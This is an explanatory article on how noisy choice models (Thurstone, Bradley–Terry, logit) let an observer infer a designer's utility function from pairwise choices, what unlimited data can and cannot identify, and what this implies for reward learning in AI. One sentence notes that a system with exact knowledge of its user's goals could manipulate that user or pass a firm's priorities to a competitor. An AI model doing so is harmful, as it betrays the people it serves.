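# Noisy and inconsistent human choices as a limit on identifying a designer's utility function

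## How utility is inferred from choices

Preference elicitation is working out what a person wants from their answers to simple questions. Engineers and scientists encounter it in design software that shows two candidate designs at a time, has the user pick one, and estimates what the user wants from a run of such picks. The estimate is a utility function, a rule that gives each design a number, with higher numbers for designs the user wants more. Psychologists, statisticians and economists developed the underlying theory over the past century by studying handwriting samples, wine tastings and commuters, and it applies to engineers with very little change. Here, the designer is the person whose choices the software records, and the observer is whoever infers the designer's goals from them, whether a software tool, an AI system or a colleague reading the log.

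People's inconsistency makes it difficult to infer utility from their choices. An engineer who picks one bracket over another on Monday may pick the other on Thursday, even though the brackets haven't changed. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites extensive evidence, going back decades, that people often choose differently when they face the same options again. An observer therefore needs a theory of the noise in choices as well as of the utility.

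### The elicitation loop

Most design problems involve conflicting aims. A lighter car, for example, tends to protect its occupants less well, and calculation cannot determine how much extra weight is worth accepting to reduce cabin crush by a centimetre. Calculation can find the Pareto front, the set of designs that nobody can improve on one aim without making another worse, but the designer has to choose a point on it. Few designers can write down a formula for their own trade-offs, and rating dozens of designs consistently on a numerical scale is hard. Choosing between two designs is much easier, so many toolmakers ask designers to do that instead.

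*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates its tool on a car-crash problem, where the aim is to minimize the vehicle's weight, its deceleration in a crash, and how far the crash pushes into the passenger compartment. The tool starts with an evolutionary search, which breeds new designs from the better members of a population, and uses no preference information until it has a rough picture of the Pareto front. It then shows the designer a few random pairs of designs and records the picks. From these it builds a decision tree that divides the space of possible cars into boxes, each with an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty. The search resumes for 100 generations, with designs in the highest-ranked box given priority for survival. The designer then chooses between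 more pairs, which the tool selects for how much the answer should improve the tree or help find a better design.

After the designer had answered twelve questions, in four rounds of three, the highest-ranked box contained cars with less than 0.07 metres of intrusion, a low to medium deceleration and a weight of at least 1,676 kilograms. The box had a minimum weight, even though the aim was to minimize weight, because extra weight allows lower deceleration or less intrusion, and this designer cared most about intrusion.

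The designer in Quadt and colleagues' test was a computer program that answered according to a fixed utility function, so they could check that their tool had found the right region. In separate runs, they added random errors to the simulated answers, and their tool and two rival tools still performed fairly well. This is decent evidence that the software can handle the kind of noise they added, but little evidence that it can handle the noise in real engineers' choices.

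Simulated designers are common in this work. Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, ran a similar loop on the design of a plant that makes PET plastic, with 10,000 candidate designs and seven objectives (return on investment and six environmental and health measures). Again, a program supplied the preferences. Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, instead recruited 40 people to use a tool that suggests car wheels and learns from the user's choices. But the participants were working towards a target shape, so the researchers knew the goal in advance and could measure how close each person got. The study also found a practical problem with the questions. Only 30,502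 of 2,450,000 parameter combinations for a wheel spoke passed basic checks on geometry and structure, and every unbuildable wheel on the screen takes some of the user's attention and gives the tool almost no information. When Owaki and colleagues trained the tool on the combinations that passed and cut nine adjustable dimensions to five, participants got closer to the target and saw more buildable wheels.

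### From a utility gap to a probability

Suppose three mounting brackets, A, B and C, have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to an engineer, and each question asks the engineer to choose between two of them. The utility gap in a question is the difference between the utilities of the two brackets, so it is 1 for A against B, 1 for B against C, and 2 for A against C. An engineer who never erred would always pick the bracket with the higher utility, whatever the size of the gap.

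A random-utility model lets the engineer err. Each time a question comes up, each bracket's utility receives a random term, and the engineer picks whichever total is higher. Bracket A beats B when the random terms do not favour B by more than the gap. The chance of that depends on how large the gap is compared with the typical size of the noise, which gives

P(A over B) = F(β(u_A − u_B)).

Here u_A and u_B are the utilities, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap between them is zero. The number β is the choice precision. At β = 0 either design is equally likely to be chosen, and at a high β the choices are nearly free of error. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) write the same formula with a noise level σ, where β = 1/σ. They also require F(x) = 1 − F(−x), so that the order of the two designs in the question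 makes no difference. The unit of the utility scale is a convention because only the product of β and the gap enters the formula, and the zero is a convention because adding the same constant to every utility leaves the gap unchanged.

The best reason to think that errors depend on the gap is empirical. People judge correctly more often as the difference between two stimuli grows, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. The pattern holds for loudness and brightness, where there is a right answer, and also for favourite colours and gambles, where the only standard is the person's own taste.

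The classic models of noisy choice all fit the formula and differ only in F. The oldest is from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone noticed that a person who compares the same two specimens repeatedly gives different verdicts, and concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. In the simplest version of his law, Case V, the impressions of all specimens fluctuate independently and equally widely, following the normal distribution (the bell curve). F is then the cumulative normal curve, and β is 1/(√2σ), where σ is the spread of a single impression. The √2 appears because a comparison involves two fluctuating impressions. The tools of Quadt and colleagues and of Dubey and colleagues still use this expression, including the √2. Thurstone defined his scale as the spacing of specimens that makes the fluctuations normal, and left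 the question of whether a single such spacing would fit all the data to experiment.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry took a different route in 1952. Their model gives each item a positive worth, and the chance that an item wins a comparison is its worth divided by the sum of the two worths. Agresti (1992), who has wine-tasters comparing chardonnays as an example, writes the model in terms of log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of picking one option divided by the probability of picking the other. In that form the log odds are simply a difference between two numbers, one for each wine. For the brackets, the worths are e², e and 1, or about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and A beats B with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. In the general formula this amounts to choosing the logistic curve, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so that

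log odds of A over B = β(u_A − u_B).

The psychologist Duncan Luce extended the rule in 1959 to menus of any length. The chance of choosing an option is its worth divided by the total worth of all options on the menu, so an engineer who sees all three brackets picks A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. The odds of choosing A over B remain about 2.7 to 1 whether or not C is offered.

In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden gave Luce's rule a basis in utility. He was studying choices such as whether to travel by car, bus or subway, and he recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Luce and Jacob Marschak. He assumed that each traveller takes the option with the highest utility, but that the analyst cannot observe part of that utility. If the unobserved parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values, Luce's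 rule follows exactly. The scientific background to McFadden's 2000 economics prize, on the Nobel Prize website (2018), credits him with this derivation, since logit models (models with the logistic F) had already been around for some time. The derivation also gives β a concrete meaning, because β is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the unobserved parts. As β grows without limit, the model approaches the textbook consumer who never errs.

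AI researchers also use the logit form, which they call "Boltzmann-rational" choice because it has the same exponential shape as the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for how often a system occupies each energy state. The form is also used when people don't choose directly between two designs. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) built a tool for planning internal radiotherapy in which the clinician tightens or loosens a limit, such as the dose to the bladder. The tool treats each adjustment as a ranking of the displayed plans and scores the ranking with Luce's rule.

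With β = 1, the three brackets are as follows. The last column uses normal noise, with β reset to about 0.62 so that both models give the same probability of choosing A over B.

| Question | Utility gap | Logit: better bracket wins | Normal noise: better bracket wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| B or C | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| A or C | 2 | 88% | 89% |

An observer would need thousands of answers to tell 88% from 89%, so for moderate gaps the choice between these two curves is mostly a matter of convenience.

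A tool cannot assume that every answer matches the designer's utilities. With the same numbers, the flip rate, which is the probability that the designer picks the design with the lower utility, is 27% for neighbouring brackets and 12% for A against C. If the designer answers each question once, all three answers match the utilities only 47% of the time. About one time in eight, the answers form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and no utility function agrees with all three. Quadt and colleagues left several established methods out of their comparison partly because those methods cannot handle inconsistent answers. A probabilistic model can handle them because it treats a circle as a moderately unlikely event and looks for the utilities that make the full set of answers most probable.

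### Where the randomness comes from

The people who developed the formula disagreed about what its random term represents. According to the Nobel Prize website, the psychological tradition treats choice as intrinsically probabilistic, while McFadden's approach treats each person's choice as fully determined and attributes the randomness to what the analyst does not know. Both interpretations lead to the same equation but to different expectations about a designer.

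Thurstone had imperfect perception in mind as the source of noise in choices. An engineer comparing two stress plots may read one as slightly better than it is, then misread them differently the next time. Such errors are common when two designs are close and rare when they are far apart, as the formula requires. Some fluctuations also cancel. Thurstone remarks that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, and a shift that raises both designs equally does not change the choice between them.

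Engineers make slips, such as clicking the wrong button, about as often when the utility gap between two options is large as when it is small. But under the logit model with β = 1, an engineer should choose the worse option only about once in 22,000 questions when the gap is 10, so a single misclick on such a pair can shift the estimated utilities a lot.

Tastes may also shift between questions. An engineer might think about cost in the morning and, after a call with the safety team, about failure loads in the afternoon. Dubey and colleagues model this shift directly instead of treating it as noise around an average utility. Their simulated decision-maker moved among economic, environmental and health priorities, and their tool was designed to estimate all three and how often each one guided the choices. This helped when the priorities did switch, but a method that assumed a single utility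 function did better when the simulated designer had one stable set of priorities.

Finally, the designer may be responding to something the observer cannot see. For example, bracket A might be awkward to weld, and the software's data might not record that. The engineer then has a good reason to pick B and will pick it again if asked. This looks like an error to the observer, but repeating the question will not average it out as it would a misreading, because the cause remains.

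The engineer's inconsistency may only delay an observer, who can still learn the engineer's goals by asking more questions. It may instead permanently hide or distort part of those goals. Someone might hope that the goals stay hidden, because a system with exact information about what its user wants is also well placed to manipulate that user or to pass a firm's priorities on to a competitor. A tool with detailed information about brackets and very little about the engineer would be useful without carrying that risk.

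## What unlimited choices reveal, and what they leave open

A few dozen answers are too few for an observer to be sure of an engineer's goals. To find the limits that more answers cannot remove, suppose the engineer answers each question about brackets A, B and C an unlimited number of times, independently each time, and chooses exactly as the logit model describes. The observer then knows every choice probability exactly. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Much of the engineer's utility function is identified, but not all of it.

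### Shift and scale

The observer can convert each probability into log odds, which are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. In the logit model, the log odds of A over B equal β(u_A − u_B).

Adding a constant c to every utility turns β(u_A − u_B) into β((u_A + c) − (u_B + c)), which has the same value because c cancels. Brackets worth 102, 101 and 100 therefore lead to the same choices as brackets worth 2, 1 and 0. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, calls adding such a constant a location shift.

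Doubling every utility and halving β leaves the log odds unchanged, because (β/2)(2u_A − 2u_B) = β(u_A − u_B). So an engineer who sees twice as much difference between brackets but chooses half as precisely gives the same answers in the same proportions.

| Utilities of A, B, C | β | Log odds, A over B | Log odds, B over C | Log odds, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 102, 101, 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
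| 4, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The observer can reject the utility function in the last row because it predicts that A beats B 88% of the time instead of 73%.

Unlimited choices would reveal any other change. Suppose some other utilities v, with precision γ, give the same log odds for every pair. Then γ(v_A − v_C) = β(u_A − u_C), and the same holds with B in place of A. Rearranging gives v = (β/γ)u plus a constant that is the same for every bracket, so v is just u stretched and shifted. Here both precisions are positive. If β could be negative, an engineer who tried to pick the worst bracket would choose with the same probabilities as one with the opposite tastes who tried to pick the best.

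Software has to print definite numbers, so programmers choose a convention. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) makes the utilities add up to zero. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), any condition that sets a weighted sum of the utilities to zero will work, provided the weights don't add up to zero. (If they did, adding the same constant to every utility would leave the sum unchanged, so the condition would not single out one set of utilities.) Most programs also set β to 1, so what they print as utility is β times utility.

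### Rankings, gaps and the price of a kilogram

The observer can still recover the ranking, because the log odds of A over B are positive exactly when A has the higher utility. The observer can also recover the ratios of utility gaps. The log odds of A over C are twice those of A over B, and β cancels when the observer divides one by the other, so the utility gap between A and C must be twice the gap between A and B. These ratios are cardinal information because they show how large one gap is relative to another. The choices of an engineer who never erred would reveal only the ranking.

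The observer also knows how often the engineer will err. The error rate between A and B depends on β times the utility gap between them, and the log odds of the choice equal that product. But the observer cannot split the product into how much the engineer cares (the gap) and how precisely the engineer chooses (β).

Utility functions for designs are often weighted sums of attributes. Suppose the engineer's utility for a bracket is −(w_m × mass + w_c × cost). The log odds of choosing one bracket over another then rise by βw_m for each kilogram it saves and fall by βw_c for each extra euro it costs. If the observer finds that βw_m is 6 and βw_c is 0.5, neither weight is known, because each is multiplied by the unknown β. But β cancels in their ratio, which is 12, so this engineer will pay €12 to save a kilogram. Such coefficients have only relative meaning, as the R software guide *utility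 models* explains. Dividing them by the price coefficient converts them to willingness to pay.

The observer can check the figure directly. If one bracket is a kilogram heavier and €12 cheaper than another, the two have the same utility, so the engineer should choose each half the time. Uncertainty about scale would do little to hide the engineer's priorities from a supplier, who could still learn from the choices how much the engineer would pay to save a kilogram.

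An observer can recover the ratio of the weights only if the designs shown don't all trade mass for cost at the same rate. Suppose every bracket in a catalogue costs exactly €10 more for each kilogram it saves. Each kilogram saved then changes the log odds by βw_m − 10βw_c, which is 6 − 5 = 1 for this engineer. Values of 11 and 1 for βw_m and βw_c would give the same result, as would 1 and 0. The observer learns only that saving a kilogram is worth more than €10 to the engineer, however many choices the engineer makes. Tools that show only designs on the Pareto front risk this problem, though few fronts are perfectly straight.

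The weights also cannot be recovered if the model gives each bracket its own free utility term on top of the weighted sum, because changes in those terms can offset any change in the value of a kilogram. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* makes this point about attributes that stay the same from one comparison to the next, and notes that the analyst has to add further constraints to separate the weights from the free terms.

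### Why the compared pairs must link up

The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so the observer does not have to ask about every pair. With exact probabilities, two questions are enough for three brackets, and n − 1 are enough for n.

But the questions have to form a connected network. Suppose the engineer compares three steel brackets, A, B and C, only with each other, and two aluminium brackets, D and E, only with each other. Adding 10 to the utilities of D and E changes none of the gaps that the engineer has judged, so it changes no answer. The observer could collect these answers forever without learning whether the engineer prefers D to A. In general, the network has a point for each design and a line between any two that the engineer has compared. If the lines connect all the points, there is one free constant, which a convention can settle.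 If the network falls into K separate pieces, there are K free constants, one for each piece. Comparisons of C with D would join the two pieces in this example and show whether the engineer prefers D to A.

Modelling utility as a weighted sum of attributes can sometimes make the extra question unnecessary. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) proves that utilities can be identified on a disconnected network when the designs share the same attribute weights, and gives an example with four items in two separate pairs. If the steel comparisons reveal how much the engineer values a kilogram and a euro, the observer can apply those values to aluminium. But the engineer may also care about aluminium itself, perhaps because it doesn't rust, and comparisons within either group can't reveal that preference.

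With a limited number of answers, the outcomes matter as well as the questions. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* recounts Ford's 1957 result that the best-fitting utilities are finite only if, for every way of splitting the designs into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. If steel designs beat aluminium designs in all 20 of their comparisons, the best-fitting utility gap between the two groups would be infinite. With enough comparisons, noise removes this problem, because an engineer with a finite β will eventually pick the worse design.

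### Comparing people and tasks

The problem of scale matters most when an observer compares people. Suppose a second engineer's answers give 3 per kilogram and 0.25 per euro, half the first engineer's figures. When one bracket is 0.2 kilograms lighter than another at the same price, the first engineer picks it 77% of the time and the second 65%. The second engineer may care half as much about everything, or may care just as much but choose half as precisely. More questions of the same kind can't settle which, because both explanations predict the same choice probabilities. The observer can still safely say that the engineers make the same trade-off, since both would pay €12 to save a kilogram.

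Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere raised this problem for logit models in 1993. They proposed a test that rescales one group's coefficients to match the other's as closely as possible, then checks whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would produce. A researcher who compared the raw coefficients could mistake a difference in noise for a difference in taste.

The same caution applies to one person doing two tasks. An engineer who chooses from rough sketches in one session and full simulation results in another will probably have a higher β in the second. The observer can identify the ratio of the two β values only by assuming that the engineer's utilities stayed the same. The comparison also assumes that β is constant within each task. If β varied from one pair of designs to the next, even the gap ratios would be in doubt.

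Measuring utility in money partly solves this problem. *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a software tutorial from the Swiss university EPFL, sets the coefficient on cost to −1 and estimates the scale. Utility is then in Swiss francs, and the other coefficients can be read as willingness to pay. In euros, the first engineer's precision becomes 0.5 and the second's 0.25, while a kilogram is worth €12 to both. This makes their trade-offs comparable, but it cannot show who cares more, since a euro may matter more to an engineer whose project is over budget.

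### Lotteries as an anchor

Gambles provide a different anchor, using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s. The observer assigns a utility of 0 to the worst bracket, C, and 1 to the best, A, then offers the engineer a choice between bracket B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The lottery might be a new casting process with a known success rate. If the engineer values a gamble by its expected utility, the lottery is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The observer adjusts p until the engineer chooses the lottery half the time, and the utility of B is then p.

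That measurement does not depend on β, because the choice is a coin flip at a gap of zero whatever the precision. The observer can then find β from how quickly the choices change on either side of that point. If B has a utility of 0.5 and a lottery with p = 0.75 beats it 62% of the time, the log odds are 0.5 over a gap of 0.25, so β is 2. (It was 1 when the brackets' utilities were 2, 1 and 0. Halving the utilities doubles β.)

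The 0 and the 1 are still conventions. The lottery adds a position for B that reflects the engineer's attitude to risk. Plain choices between brackets had already put B halfway, but only because the engineer mistakes B for A as often as C for B. The two methods agree if one utility function governs both the engineer's errors and attitude to risk. Otherwise they can differ. For example, an engineer who dreads ending up with C might refuse the lottery until p reached 0.7, which would put B at 0.7 instead of halfway.

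Stated odds have another advantage when the options are uncertain. Suppose the success rate of the casting process is unknown, and the engineer chooses it over B half the time. The engineer may think the process works 50% of the time and value B at 0.5, or think it works 80% of the time and value B at 0.8. The choice depends on both beliefs and utilities, and a lottery with stated odds removes the dependence on beliefs.

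Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, worked out when such lotteries are enough. With K possible outcomes, the observer needs at least K lotteries whose probabilities vary in enough directions to solve for every utility, and menus that link them all, directly or through one another. The log odds then determine the utilities except for their zero point and scale. Setting the worst outcome's utility to 0 and the best's to 1 fixes both, leaving only β unknown.

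In simulations, the lotteries barely helped. Over 100 rounds with three outcomes, Helzner replaced 25 of 50 choices between uncertain options with choices between lotteries, and the range of uncertainty around the utilities shrank by about 0.8%. Adding ordinary data did more for β, as going from 25 uncertain choices to 50 cut the error in its estimate by 27%. Helzner had not selected the lotteries to be informative, and suggests that a choice between the middle outcome for sure and an even gamble on the best and worst might work better. Even so, a proof that something is identified doesn't guarantee that an observer will learn it from 50 choices.

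Helzner also estimated precision for two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task the models chose which insurance claims to send for investigation, and in another they chose which gambles on urns to accept. These tests kept the 0-to-1 convention but left out the lotteries with stated odds. Each model made 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls how random its output is. GPT-4o's precision fell as the temperature rose in both tasks, from about 110 to about 52 on the urn gambles. Claude's results were too uncertain to show a trend. Helzner compares precision only within a task, because the 0 and the 1 stand for different outcomes in the two tasks.

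The choices could not identify the models' beliefs, and more choices among the same items would not have helped. The statistical model had 64 unknown belief parameters in the claims task and 96 in the urn task, but each task had only 30 items, which give only 29 independent utility differences.

Even when a utility function is identified, it may be hard to approximate with finite data. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, point out that an observer can fit larger and larger sets of choices perfectly with utility functions that converge to the wrong one. They prove that this does not happen for many standard theories of choice under uncertainty when the payoffs are in money and more money is always better. Requiring every candidate utility function to increase with money rules out the misleading sequences. Designers often have similar preferences, since nobody wants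 a bracket to be heavier for its own sake, but the proof covers only money.

### When the designer's taste shifts

So far the engineer has had one utility function and made errors in applying it. If the randomness comes instead from tastes that shift between questions, the observer has to identify a distribution over preferences, such as "weight comes first on half of all days and cost on the other half", rather than a single function. Block and Marschak set out the general theory of such models in 1960, and Fishburn later showed that even unlimited choice data can fit more than one distribution.

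Fishburn's construction takes two rankings and swaps their lower halves. Suppose designs A and B are both far stronger than C and D. A is lighter but more expensive than B, and C is lighter but more expensive than D. One engineer ranks them A, B, C, D on the half of days when weight matters and B, A, D, C on the other half, when cost matters. Another engineer ranks them A, B, D, C on half of all days and B, A, C, D on the rest. Both engineers choose A over B half the time and C over D half the time, and neither ever chooses C or D when A or B is available, so their choice frequencies are the same for every menu.

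These engineers would still be quite different to work for, because on any one day the first uses the same criterion, weight or cost, for both choices, and the second never does. Choice frequencies lose this information because they treat each menu separately. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, reports that Dutta and colleagues (2026) recovered a unique distribution from a new kind of data that follows a path of pairwise choices. A design tool that logs answers in order, with the time of each, already collects something similar, provided that tastes last longer than a single question.

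Restricting the possible tastes can also solve the problem. Suppose A differs from B in mass and cost by the same amounts as C differs from D, and the designs in each pair are equally strong. If utility is a weighted sum of mass, cost and strength, the difference in utility between A and B equals the difference between C and D. Nobody with that kind of utility function could choose A over B by weight and D over C by cost on the same day, so only the first engineer remains possible.

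Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that the distribution of tastes is unique if every taste follows expected utility and the options are lotteries. Lin gives a short proof. How often a lottery is chosen over a slightly altered version of itself shows how often a particular combination of the utilities is positive. Trying every alteration gives the distribution of every such combination, and by a standard theorem in probability, these distributions together determine the joint distribution of the utilities. The same reasoning should work for shifting attribute weights if the observer can vary the attributes freely and there is no other noise.

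It is hard to predict which models give a unique distribution. Lin proves that the distribution is still unique when people are also averse to disappointment, which adds one parameter to expected utility. Uniqueness fails for a broader family of preferences, as a geometric version of Fishburn's swap shows. In a third model, weighted expected utility, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. An observer therefore cannot assume that a model guarantees uniqueness just because it has few parameters or resembles one that does. Even where uniqueness fails in general, some choice frequencies are consistent with only one distribution, and Turansick (2022), as Lin notes, found exactly which ones.

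A log can also mix the tastes of two people who share an account. If each follows a Bradley–Terry model, their tastes are easier to separate. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* cites a 2022 proof that, apart from exceptional cases, two such sets of utilities can be separated when there are at least five designs and every pair is compared. The observer still won't know which set belongs to which person.

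### What the observer wants to do with the answer

Adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which design is best, so an observer who knows the function only up to those changes can still recommend the right bracket. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the equivalent point in *When Your AIs Deceive You* about AI systems trained on people's comparisons of their behaviour. If the people follow the logit model with a known β and see everything relevant, exact choice probabilities determine the value of each course of events up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best, and neither would an unknown β, which only scales the values.

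Ambiguity about shifting tastes can be just as harmless. The two engineers in Fishburn's example have the same choice probabilities for every menu, so a tool that only has to predict the next pick does not have to distinguish between them.

Even the exact probability of every choice between individual brackets may not be enough to advise an engineer on risky decisions, because none of those choices involves a lottery. Suppose a process would produce bracket A 60% of the time and C otherwise, and the alternative is B for certain. If the utilities inferred from the engineer's choices are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, the process has an expected utility of 0.6, so a tool would recommend it over B. But an engineer who refuses such gambles until the chance of A reaches 70% would prefer B, and the recommendation would be wrong.

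The problem of scale also affects decisions for a group. Suppose one engineer prefers A to B with log odds of 2, and a colleague prefers B to A with log odds of 1. A tool that sets β to 1 for both and adds up their utilities will choose A. But if the colleague's β is really one third, the colleague's utility gap is 3, and the total favours B. Setting everyone's β to 1 gives more weight to engineers who choose more consistently, whether or not they care more about the outcome.

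## Why noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones

An engineer who sometimes makes mistakes is, in one respect, easier to learn from than one who never does. Suppose brackets A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to one engineer and 2, 0.2 and 0 to another, who thinks B is barely better than C. If neither ever errs, both always choose A over B or C, and B over C, so an observer can't tell them apart however many of these choices they see. If both follow the logit model with β = 1, the first engineer chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, while the second does so 86% and 55% of the time. The observer can use these error rates to estimate where B's utility lies between those of A and C.

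Errors carry this information only because they become rarer as the utility gap grows. If an engineer misclicked on one question in ten regardless of which brackets were being compared, they would pick the better bracket 90% of the time in every comparison, and the observer would again learn only how the engineer ranks the brackets.

Perfect choices reveal least when the list of designs is fixed and the observer knows nothing about where the utilities come from. If the observer can adjust the designs, a perfect engineer's choices reveal trade-offs quickly. An engineer who values a kilogram at €12 will pay €11 extra for a bracket that is one kilogram lighter, but not €13, so six well-chosen prices can narrow the possible value of a kilogram from a range of €0–€64 to a range €1 wide. Noise only makes this kind of search harder. It helps when the observer cannot vary the designs smoothly, as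 with three finished brackets from three suppliers.

### Turning error rates into a scale

Psychologists have used people's errors to build measurement scales since Gustav Fechner's work on sensation in the nineteenth century. An old adage in the field is that "equally often noticed differences are equal", with the proviso "unless noticed always or never". For example, if people confuse weights A and B as often as weights B and C, the difference in felt heaviness is the same for both pairs.

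Economists were slower to accept the idea. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace this reluctance to the early twentieth century, when Vilfredo Pareto and his followers found that the theory of consumer demand needs only a ranking of goods. Many economists came to believe that choices could never show more than a ranking. In 1935 R. G. D. Allen wrote that an assumption about the intensity of preferences "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice" and needs support from introspection or questioning.

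Allen's claim is right about a person who always makes the same choice from the same options. Gérard Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, which lists Allen's note among its references, showed that choice probabilities can supply what single choices cannot. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, summarize the result. The aim is a utility function u for which

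P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d),

so that a more lopsided choice always means a larger gap. Such a function exists if the probabilities meet three conditions. The most important is that whenever P(a over b) is at least P(c over d), P(a over c) is at least P(b over d). This is the least anyone could ask for, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). The other two conditions rule out holes and jumps. If one design beats a 60% of the time and another beats it 80% of the time, there must be designs that beat it at every rate in between, and P(x over z) must vary continuously with P(x over y) and P(y over z). The resulting function is unique apart from its zero and its unit.

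This theorem does not assume a particular curve, such as the logit. An observer with a large catalogue of brackets could do without one by looking for a bracket M that loses to A exactly as often as it beats C. Equal rates mean equal gaps whatever the curve, so M is halfway between A and C in utility. Finding the midpoints between A and M and between M and C gives the quarter points, and further halving gives a utility scale as fine as the observer likes. With only three brackets and an unknown curve, the observer learns much less. If A beats B more often than B beats C, the observer can tell that B lies in the lower half of the range, but not where.

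The method assumes that errors depend only on the utility gap between options. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) places Debreu's model among those that ignore how different the options are from each other. Suppose two brackets are identical except that one is ten grams lighter. An engineer will pick the lighter one practically every time because the heavier one has no offsetting advantage, and the observer will mistake a trivial gap for a huge one. Davidson and Marschak give a similar example with money. Anyone will take six cents over five, or a large sum over nothing. If equal choice frequencies meant equal utility gaps, the extra cent would be worth as much as the large sum. Davidson and Marschak called this absurd and restricted their theory to sets of options in which no choice is ever certain.

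It is also debatable whether the scale measures how much a person wants something. An engineer, for example, might find two brackets very easy to rank without caring much which one goes into production. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who worked on several ways of measuring utility differences, clearly thought that choices between gambles could measure differences in preference, but Baccelli and Mongin are less sure that he thought choice probabilities could.

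### What perfect comparisons leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a version of the result for AI systems that learn from people's comparisons of behaviour. These systems estimate a reward function, which gives a number to each step of a behaviour. The behaviour's value is the sum of these numbers, with later steps counting for less.

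Skalse and colleagues compare kinds of data by grouping together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data in unlimited quantity. The smaller the groups, the less ambiguous the data. Their Theorems 3.8 to 3.12 cover people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, their comparisons of complete runs, and their choices between lotteries over complete runs. "Noisy" in the table means Boltzmann noise (the logit model) with a known β.

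| Kind of comparison | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy, any stretches | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy, complete runs | How reward is spread along a run, and the rewards for unreachable steps |
| Perfect, any stretches | The rewards for impossible steps, the scale and, in some environments, the relative sizes of rewards |
| Perfect, complete runs | At least the scale, how reward is spread along a run, and the rewards for unreachable steps |
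| Perfect, lotteries over complete runs | The scale, how reward is spread along a run, and the rewards for unreachable steps |

Spreading reward differently along a run here means moving it between steps so that every complete run's total changes by the same amount. This freedom corresponds to the free constant in a bracket's utility. Comparisons of short stretches remove it because they include comparisons with an empty stretch, which is worth exactly zero. Knowing β fixes the scale in the noisy cases.

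For either kind of behaviour, noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity than perfect ones. The difference matters when outcomes involve chance. Skalse and colleagues point out that most kinds of data they studied are enough to work out the best behaviour in a fixed environment, but perfect comparisons are not, because you can't tell from a ranking alone whether a gamble is worth taking.

They also warn that the advantage of noise depends heavily on its structure and on unlimited data. The observer needs the exact probability of every choice, which means asking about each pair many times. Boltzmann noise ties that probability to the difference in value between the two options, but many other kinds of noise don't. They add that real people are rarely exactly Boltzmann-rational, and the theorems don't show how much an observer can learn from a small data set.

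### Two impossibility results

Companies that train language models collect many comparisons between responses, so it matters in practice what rankings alone can reveal. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the model its developer likes best.

The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. A developer who cares more about the first prompt prefers model 1, and one who cares more about the second prefers model 2. Both developers rank the responses to each prompt the same way, so their comparisons are identical. Any method must therefore choose the same model for both, which will be wrong for one of them. A design tool with a single default setting for a whole product range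 would have the same problem if one setting made better aircraft brackets and another made better shelf brackets.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* how large the loss can be. They treat a language model as a collection of m skills plus a rule that decides which skill handles each query, with far more possible queries than skills. For any such model and any training method, there is some utility function for which the best achievable result beats the actual one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The option missed is typically a good compromise, such as a bracket that is a close second on every machine. It loses to each machine's specialist, and the comparisons don't show that the specialists do badly on the other machines.

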